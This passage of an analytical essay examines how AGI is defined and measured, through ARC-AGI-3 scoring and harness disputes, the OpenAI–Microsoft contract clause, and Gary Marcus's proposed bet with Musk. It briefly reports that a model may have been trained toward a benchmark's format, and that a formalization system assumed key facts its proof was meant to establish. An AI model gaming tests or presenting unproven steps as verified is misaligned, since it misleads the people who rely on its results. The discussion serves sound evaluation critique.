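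Cognizant researchers trained a very small model only on ARC data, and it solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. The model is nowhere near AGI, so its score supports Aguilera Briones's worry that the tests may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 short games, 110 of which the Foundation keeps private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a container and another pours paint, then use both to copy a picture in the corner.

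Early models often noticed details of a game without understanding the game itself. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how Anthropic's Opus 4.7 found the key for rotating by its fourth move and the key for pouring by its sixth, but never combined the two. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade classic Breakout.

The Foundation says that humans can solve all the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The Foundation excluded games that didn't meet this standard. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans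 reliably score over 90 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

A system's score on a level it completes is:

(human actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the human baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 100 per cent, one that takes 40 gets 25 per cent and one that takes 80 gets about 6 per cent. Systems can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline, but no game's total can exceed 100 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level carries 1/15 of the weight and the last carries 5/15. A system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. If it takes twice as many actions as people do on those three levels, it scores 10 per cent.

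*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count towards the score, so thinking does not count against the system. The score also excludes what the system learned before the game began, which Chollet's formula would include. The Foundation instead tries to make the games so unfamiliar that earlier training is little help.

The Foundation changed the human baseline soon after launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was originally the second-best of the ten players. By late April it was the median described above, which is easier to match. No leading model reached 1 per cent under either rule.

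Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (best at launch, under the revised rule) | 0.5% | Not reported |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Not reported |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| Anthropic's Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | Not reported |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
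| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The Foundation credited Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 to better logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format had become public. Anthropic could therefore have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 did about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5, which it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3. On a Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. These results suggest that the jump on ARC-AGI-3 overstates how much better the model had become at learning new games, though they don't prove that Anthropic trained for the test.

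### The harness dispute

At launch, the Foundation refused to count scores from specially built harnesses, because a harness can contain its designers' ideas about how to play. It had good evidence for this concern. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The Foundation held that a real AGI wouldn't need such help.

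OpenAI objected instead to the standard harness. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders reported that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its recent moves and brief notes, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and had the system summarize old material rather than deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced only about a sixth as much text.

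ARC Prize answered that a common setup, without any one company's special settings, keeps the comparison fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people also disputed whether the setup was even-handed, mainly over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked some useful features.

ARC Prize was testing with both harnesses by the time GPT-6 Astra came out. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the one that kept the model's reasoning. The best run cost about $19,000 with the second harness, compared with $26,000 with the standard one.

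ARC Prize defends the 62.7 per cent figure on the grounds that every company's model gets the same simple interface and all the information it needs to solve the games. The model has to decide what to write down for later, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent, which suggests that a model can do well under these conditions. ARC Prize also can't inspect the hidden reasoning that the other harness preserves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* complains that OpenAI used the higher figure to declare an AGI era.

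The case for accepting the 99.9 per cent figure is that OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way. People, too, remember what they were thinking before their last move. The two settings also contain no advice about the games, so the Foundation's evidence about the Duke harness doesn't count against them.

The 99.9 per cent figure is better for comparing AI with people, because the human players also kept their memories. The 62.7 per cent figure is more useful for comparing models on one interface, though that interface may suit some models better than others. The Next Web's headline is misleading because both figures came from a model working inside a harness.

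At maximum effort, with its reasoning preserved, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. But its best run cost about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human", as ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires, therefore depends on whether we measure efficiency in actions or in money.

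### What a perfect score would prove

OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. A test is saturated when systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. The best models have saturated ARC-AGI-3 when their reasoning is preserved, but not with the standard harness, where Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are still more than ten points apart.

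ARC Prize had warned at launch that saturation would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it repeated the point about Astra, writing that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life, and they test a limited kind of learning. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of ARC-AGI-1, notes that "skill acquisition" there means working out a rule within a single puzzle. In ARC-AGI-3 the learning lasts for a whole game, but a system could still get full marks and remember none of it the next day, a weakness for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave a score of zero.

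Lukas Donkers, one of the game developers, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that beating the test wouldn't mean we have AGI, but that we can be very confident we don't while it remains unsolved. Turing's game was the reverse, since he thought a machine could fail it and still be intelligent. Donkers's rule also depends on which harness is used. By that rule, GPT-6.2 Astra is not AGI if the standard score counts, but the question remains open if the score from the other harness counts instead.

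The Foundation describes its tests as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and expects to need new versions as AI improves. Updating the tests is sensible for guiding research, but a bet or contract would have to name one version. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require systems to come up with genuinely new ideas. Many people might fail that too, so a low score would be weaker evidence that AI still falls short of an ordinary person.

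## Definitions by economic output, and the contract that relied on one

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005 that the field replace the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", according to his paper as quoted by the Foresight Institute. The fraction of those jobs they can do measures progress toward passing. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. A program that can't control a robot couldn't do the last two, even if it scored well on DeepMind's ten faculties.

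MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists the employment test alongside other practical tests. In one, a robot must walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In another, it must enroll at a university and earn a degree. MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, considers the employment test harder than either.

Nilsson argued that researchers should meet the test with general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than by building one machine for each job. But counting jobs doesn't show which approach researchers used, since ten thousand specialized machines could do as much work as one versatile system.

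Still, economic definitions have important advantages. Most people want to know whether AGI will take their job, make them richer or give its owners enormous power, and these outcomes depend heavily on what work AI can do. *Beyond the Turing Test* accordingly treats whether AI can "hold down a job" as the key question. Paid work also has a human baseline, because people already do it, and judges, because employers and customers already decide whether it is good enough.

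The economic definition is also hard to meet just by training for the test. A model trained on ARC's colored grids may be good only at those grids, but one trained to keep books well can do work the definition covers. This advantage holds only if models are tested on the jobs themselves. If testers use a few hundred sample tasks instead, companies can train for those as they can for any other test.

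### What the charter leaves open

The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, dates the charter to April 2018. Nearly every word of the definition would have to be defined more precisely before anyone could use it.

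Whether a system can do "most" work depends on how work is measured. If office work makes up 40 per cent of a country's jobs but 60 per cent of its wages, and physical work makes up the rest, then a system that does all the office work and no physical work does most of the country's work by wages but less than half by jobs. Neither measure would count raising children at home, which is valuable but unpaid.

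"Economically valuable" is harder still to define, because AI changes what work is worth. If AI takes over bookkeeping completely, the price of bookkeeping will fall toward the cost of running the software, and the bookkeepers will find other jobs. Once this happens in enough occupations, most of the work that still pays well will be work that AI can't do. A system could then keep improving for years without ever outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The parties to a bet or contract could avoid this by fixing the list of jobs and wages as of a certain date, but the charter doesn't do so.

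It is also unclear how much human supervision a "highly autonomous" system can need. If a system does a day's bookkeeping in ten minutes and an accountant spends two hours checking it, the employer saves about three quarters of a working day, but the system may not count as highly autonomous. The charter doesn't mention cost either. A system that drafts slightly better contracts than a lawyer, but costs ten times as much, outperforms the lawyer only on quality. It is also unclear whether a system must outperform the average lawyer or the best one.

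Finally, "outperform" could mean that AI is able to do the work better or that it already does. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure the ability without putting the system to work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested 10 per cent growth in the world economy as a benchmark, which clearly depends on AI being used.

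People who paraphrase the charter often settle some of these questions without noticing. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's definition as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. This version leaves out physical work, includes systems that only match humans, and is based only on what the system can do, each of which makes AGI easier to reach.

### Two attempts to measure paid work

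Two studies from late 2025 show how much depends on these choices. At OpenAI, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval* from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. They chose occupations in each sector that account for a large share of wages and consist mainly of work at a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, each with a finished human version. Other professionals then compared the AI and human versions without knowing which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human version 47.6 per cent of the time. By December, OpenAI was reporting 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2.

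*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and small video games. On average, a project had taken a freelancer about 29 hours and was worth about $630. Each agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

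In the autumn of 2025, AI could do as well as people on almost half of economically valuable work by one measure and about a fortieth by another. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work tested. The *GDPval* tasks were shorter, came with full instructions and usually ended in a document, while many of the freelance projects were long and required good design judgment.

These models are more than a year old, and the best current ones would very probably do better on both tests. But higher scores wouldn't settle whether a system meets the charter's definition. Neither test includes physical work, a client who changes their mind halfway through, or a colleague who has to be persuaded. Both count a tie with a person as a success, although the charter requires a system to outperform people. Both measure what AI can do in a trial, so they give no direct evidence of how much work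 it has taken over.

### The contract

For almost seven years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI relied on the charter's definition of AGI, or something based on it. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

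The contract's definition is almost identical to the charter's, but it refers to "a system" instead of "systems". Under the charter, a thousand specialized programs might together count as AGI. Read literally, the contract requires a single system to meet the definition by itself, which is closer to what Nilsson wanted.

OpenAI's public announcement of the deal described AGI differently, as a system that would master a field of study to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. A system could do that in physics, law and music and still be unable to do most jobs. One that was slightly better than the average clerk, driver and cook at their own work might satisfy the contract without being a world expert in anything.

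Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune reports that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. The worry was reasonable, since the definition was vague and OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that it had met it.

### A hundred billion dollars

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly made their definition of AGI more concrete in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison quotes these terms from a December 2024 report by The Information, which was based on documents OpenAI gave to investors.

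A $100 billion profit threshold is a very odd definition of general intelligence. A company could earn that much from one very successful drug or from advertising, without a general system. Or three companies could develop equally capable general systems in the same year and compete until none made a profit. Money is easy to count, but how much a system makes depends on luck and competitors as well as its abilities. Other tests that use money have the same defect. Suleyman proposed a much smaller sum in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has used a billion-dollar company as a criterion.

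The threshold makes more sense as a commercial term, because it was more or less a repayment condition labeled "AGI". OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, so Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay investors everything they were due.

The reported wording still leaves room for dispute, because OpenAI's systems needed only "the ability to generate" the profits. If OpenAI had forecast $100 billion in profit from a new model before selling it, the two companies could have argued over the forecast, much as they could have over "most economically valuable work".

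### The panel

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced new terms. OpenAI (2025) would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The new terms also reduced what depended on it, and six months later the companies changed them again:

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
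| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Sales of access to OpenAI's models through an API, the interface other software uses | Only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, until AGI | On any cloud service |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

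The revenue share was the most obvious source of dispute. Reuters puts it at about 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, so a verdict that AGI had been reached would eventually have saved OpenAI about $2 billion for every $10 billion it took in. Microsoft also owned roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, so for every dollar it lost in payments, its stake would have gained about 27 cents in value.

Giving the final decision to an expert panel instead of OpenAI was a clear improvement, but the announcement did not explain how the panel would make it. TechRadar asked who would sit on the panel, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem* asked who would choose them. The companies also did not say what evidence the experts would see, how large a majority they would need, how long they could take or whether either side could appeal. The panel would check OpenAI's declarations, but the companies did not say what would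 happen if OpenAI had built AGI and preferred not to declare it.

It isn't clear which definition the panel would have used. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same", but they didn't repeat the definition. It could have been the 2019 wording, the reported profit threshold, a combination of the two, or something never made public. Applying the 2019 wording would have required evidence about thousands of occupations, while applying the profit threshold would have been mostly an accounting task.

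The two chief executives would probably have advised the panel differently. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that the world hadn't changed much as a result, according to Reuters. Nadella had dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking". Altman's remark apparently didn't count as a declaration under the contract, since in February the companies still described the process as unchanged.

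Reuters compares the arrangement with catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what the bonds covered. Catastrophe bonds have since moved toward triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. When one drug company buys another, part of the price may similarly depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

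Drug approval is the more useful comparison because it also depends on expert judgment. A contract can rely on that judgment because the agency existed before the deal, has established procedures and would review the drug anyway. The AGI panel would have existed only because of the contract, and nobody outside the two companies could have looked up its earlier decisions to predict its ruling.

### The end of the clause

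On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced the trigger with dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applies, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reads it the same way. They are almost certainly right, at least about the payments and the license, because under the announced terms a declaration of AGI would change neither.

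According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause of the change was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach their existing contract. The analysts Foley quotes also discuss commercial matters, such as regulators' concerns about customers being locked in to Microsoft and the advantages of offering models from several suppliers. The companies did not drop the clause over a failed attempt to apply the definition, as there is no public sign that the panel ever considered a case. The change also does not show whether either company thought AGI was close.

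The new terms do show that two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake ended up preferring fixed dates to a definition of AGI. OpenAI gave "greater predictability" as one benefit. Both sides can plan around 2030, which they could not have done around the verdict of an unnamed panel applying an unpublished standard, even a good one.

In August 2025, Altman had already called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. Reuters reports that after the October agreement he told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that stop when it reaches AGI, because AGI was a "near-term thing". Yet Reuters also cites a report that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If that report is accurate, someone may still have to decide what AGI means in a contract.

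The change also lowered the financial stakes of claiming that AGI had been reached. Under the October terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI could have started a process that cost Microsoft billions of dollars. By the time OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether that was true.

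## Gary Marcus's offer to bet Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk tweeted to Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder, that 2029 felt like a pivotal year, adding, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" (The Next Web, *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet*, 2022). Gary Marcus, who had argued for years that AI relied too heavily on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, offered to bet $100,000 that Musk was wrong. He tried to write terms that would let two people who disagreed about AGI settle the bet.

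*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes the next few days. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and others soon brought the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet online alongside an older one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. An AI conference offered to stage a debate. A week after the original post, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus added a note that Musk had still not responded.

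Marcus offered Musk the bet in 2022, and Musk never accepted. People sometimes refer to the offer as a bet from 2023, and Marcus may have helped to spread both the wrong year. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage say in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that they took their tasks from bets Marcus had proposed "in 2023 and 2024". But all ten tasks appear in what Marcus wrote in 2022 and April 2024, so "2023" is probably a slip. He doesn't seem to have renewed the offer to Musk in 2023.

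### The terms

In his letter to Musk, Marcus calls the term AGI "pretty vague, and that's not good for either of us". He defines it in one line as intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least roughly as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name, told Marcus he was happy with the definition, but two people could still argue indefinitely over whether a particular system was resourceful enough.

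So Marcus added five tasks, adapted from a list that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had just written for someone working with the forecasting website Metaculus. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text
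3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, or by talking to a user who isn't an expert, without just gluing together existing libraries
5. take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if anyone's AI could do at least three of the five tasks. If AI managed only one or two, Marcus argued, nobody could say it had achieved the "general" part of AGI.

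The letter didn't say whether one system had to do all three. In June 2024 Marcus added the words "with a single system", arguing that three separate systems obviously wouldn't be general. OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft differed on the same point. Requiring a single system is sensible, but if Musk had accepted the bet in 2022, he could fairly have complained about a condition added two years later.

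The letter clearly settles two of the six things a definition has to settle, the tasks and the rule for combining them. It doesn't name a judge or say how many films or kitchens the test must include, how much time or money the system may use, or which people to compare it with. Marcus knew the terms were unfinished and asked Musk to get in touch to agree on the ground rules.

The vaguest words in the list, "reliably" and "arbitrary", are also the most important to Marcus's argument. He told Musk that AI does well in common situations, for which it has huge amounts of data, and badly in unusual ones. His example was a Tesla that had recently driven itself into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. He was betting that AI would still fail on an unusual novel or in a badly arranged kitchen. Testing only typical cases would make the tasks easier to judge but also easier to pass, because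 it would leave out the cases where Marcus expected AI to fail.

### Films and novels

A fair test of either task needs material that the system hasn't seen. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) pointed out that language models could already talk about *Les Misérables*, which people have discussed so much that a model can repeat what they said. The post assumed that Marcus meant a novel nobody had discussed. The 2022 terms don't mention this, but Marcus and Brundage require new films and novels, forbid the system to read reviews, and want it to know when to laugh.

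"Reliably" is harder to define. Suppose a system correctly answers 188 of 200 questions about ten new novels, or 94 per cent. How impressive that is depends on whether careful human readers average 90 per cent or 99. Marcus's one-line definition compares AI's reliability with that of people, so a human baseline would be consistent with his offer, but the task itself doesn't mention one. Testers would also have to avoid questions on which good readers disagree, as they often do about motives.

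By December 2024, 402 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* put the chance of success before 2030 at 99 per cent. The site's forecast for the film task was also 99 per cent. These forecasts are weaker evidence than a test on new books and films would be.

The film task is slightly more doubtful because a system has to follow pictures, speech and music together for two hours. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, scored GPT-5 in 2025 and found it much worse at visual processing than at reading. Models have improved a great deal since. The best ones can very probably do the novel task now, and probably the film task, unless the judges take "reliably" to mean almost never making a mistake.

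### Ten thousand lines without a bug

If the coding task is taken literally, nobody could ever show that an AI had passed it. A program that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody tried. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program meets a specification, but only if somebody has first written it in precise mathematical terms, and Marcus's task starts from ordinary language.

Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a question based on this task. Its creator called "bug-free" silly and untestable. *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* instead requires the AI's code to have no more bugs than a human programmer's version would. The AI may use libraries about as much as programmers normally do, and it can pass by succeeding on typical projects even if it fails on highly specialized ones. Traders put the chance of success at 80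 per cent. This version is much easier to judge, but allowing failure on highly specialized projects removes many of the unusual cases that Marcus was counting on.

The closest evidence comes from software that AI has rebuilt. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the testing organization METR, tests whether a model can recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The new version's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the model never sees. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

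The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one involving a rarely used command for editing dates. That single bug is enough to fail under Marcus's wording, but the result would almost certainly pass under Manifold's, since few engineers would make only one mistake in a program of that size.

MirrorCode also doesn't test whether a model notices gaps in a request and asks about them, as a good programmer would. The original program determines what the new version should do in every situation, whereas a user who isn't an expert will leave gaps. For example, a florist who asks for software to run the shop probably won't say what should happen when a customer cancels an order after half the flowers have gone out.

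Epoch AI also can't rule out that models had seen some of the original programs in training, since they are open source. It doubts that this explains most of the results, because models succeeded on several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they had apparently seen. The models still can't complete everything in the benchmark, so whether they can do such work "reliably" is also in doubt. But if Marcus and Musk had agreed to compare AI with professional programmers on ordinary projects, Marcus would be in serious danger of losing this task.

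### Arbitrary proofs

Mathematicians write proofs for one another and skip steps that any expert could fill in. To have a computer check a proof, someone has to rewrite it in a language such as Lean, with every definition and step spelled out. This is called formalization, and in 2022 it was slow, specialized work.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, following a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof. A researcher gave them occasional instructions, such as which major theorem to finish soon. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which results depended on which.

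Two months later the company Axiom Math announced that its agents had formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the work's roughly 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of Lean.

Both projects are far larger than almost any single proof a judge would be likely to choose. But "arbitrary" means that the judge chooses the proof, whereas Anthropic and Axiom picked their own targets and could keep trying until they succeeded. Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a multi-year effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, called Anthropic's result a big step towards automatically formalizing the modern literature, which implies that this goal has not yet been reached.

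A November 2026 experiment is much closer to Marcus's task. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an automated system on 20 papers about mathematical optimization. Lean accepted all 20 results. Four experts then compared the formal statements with the papers and judged 473 of 494, or 95.7 per cent, to be faithful. The other 21 came from seven papers, so the system got only 13 of the 20 papers, or 65 per cent, entirely right.

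Lean can't catch errors of this kind. If a paper proves that a method always finds the best answer, but the system formalizes the weaker claim that it does so under some extra condition, Lean will still confirm the weaker claim because it is true. Bai and colleagues found a case in which the system had assumed key facts that the paper's proof was supposed to establish.

Marcus and Brundage later made the proof task more precise, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. In their version, the system gets 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and must convert all of them. The papers rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or within easy reach of them. Converting 13 out of 20 papers from a single area would fail. However, Bai and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra, which was no longer OpenAI's strongest model, so a newer one might well do better.

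The libraries matter because a proof can rest on decades of earlier work that nobody has formalized. Math, Inc.'s system produced around 120,000 lines of Lean from only the published paper on the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions, but one of the company's researchers told Scientific American that many areas still lacked the building blocks. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of the main theorems of seven research papers, only two of which needed no assumptions beyond those built into Lean. Bai and colleagues first had to build a supporting library, partly by formalizing a textbook. The Stacks Project should help in algebraic geometry, which an Axiom researcher described as a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics.

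Some published proofs can't be converted into formal proofs as written, because they are wrong or ambiguous. Wiles's first version, in 1993, had a gap that took a year to repair, and no system could legitimately have turned it into a valid formal proof without fixing that gap. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that asks the author whenever a statement has more than one reading, which helps only if the author is available to answer. "Arbitrary" therefore has to mean something like "any correct and clearly stated". Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* avoids the problem by requiring at least 75 per cent of the proofs that mathematicians post on the preprint server arXiv in 2029. Traders gave that a 70 per cent chance.

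The parties would also have to agree on what "convert" means. OpenAI published a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. That may be enough for a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem is true. But Marcus asked for the proof to be converted, and a system that did the same with a paper from the literature would have verified the theorem without converting the paper's proof.

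In 2022, converting written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check seemed to be the task in Marcus's bet that demanded the most expertise. AI can now do this for many papers, including some very hard ones, but nobody has shown that it can do it for whatever paper a judge picks.

### Any kitchen

Cooking is third on Marcus's list of five tasks, which runs from those most people find easiest to those that need expertise. For AI, it is the hardest of the five. It extends a test, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

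Metaculus wrote detailed criteria for the cooking task, and Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* reproduces them. A robot must prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes from an ordinary cookbook, in at least three kitchens that it didn't see in training. It may take no more than 130 per cent of a professional's time, and at most 1 per cent of its dishes may fail. It gets up to a week to learn where everything is.

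Under the failure limit, a robot that cooks only twenty dishes has to get every one right, because one failure would be 5 per cent. Yet twenty successes wouldn't show that its true failure rate is as low as 1 per cent. A robot that ruins one dish in twenty on average still has about a 36 per cent chance of cooking twenty in a row without a failure (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 dishes in a row with no failures, which many competent home cooks would not manage.

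In September 2025, the Metaculus question *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* showed a 26 per cent chance of success before 2030. Marcus has also predicted that humanoid home robots over five feet tall will still be demonstrations in 2029. In March 2026, traders on Manifold gave that prediction a 32 per cent chance. Many people apparently expect such robots to be widely available by then, though the robots may not be able to cook.

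### Whether the tasks are fair

Some readers complained in 2022 that the cooking task tests robotics. An AI might know exactly how to make an omelette but lack a hand that can hold the pan. That AI could still count as AGI under the definition from Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, which doesn't require a body.

Marcus considers physical skill part of the AGI problem. In his letter, he quotes two psychologists who list "moving a limb" among the things a mind does, alongside planning a vacation and understanding a sentence. The Next Web quotes him saying that a general-purpose robot must understand what people want and plan how to do it safely, as well as control its movements. He had a particular reason to raise this with Musk, who was promising a humanoid robot called Optimus. Marcus wrote that the roads a car drives on are much alike from town to town, while every home is different.

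Marcus is right that cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen takes a lot of intelligence, but a failure wouldn't show whether the problem was the AI or the robot's hardware. Testers could find out by having a person operate the same robot by remote control. If the person can make dinner with it and the AI can't, the hardware isn't the reason. The 2022 terms include no such check. When Marcus and Brundage drew up their own list, they dropped physical tasks, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

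Another complaint was that most people would fail several of the tasks and are still generally intelligent, so failing them shouldn't disqualify a machine. Hardly anyone can formalize a research proof, and perhaps no programmer has ever written 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

Marcus's answer would presumably start from the three-of-five rule. A reasonably bright adult who can cook could pass by doing the film, novel and cooking tasks, which take only everyday skills. The rule works less well for an AI without a body, which can't cook and so must do three of the other four tasks. Any three of those include either the code or the proofs, so the AI needs at least one expert skill that most people lack.

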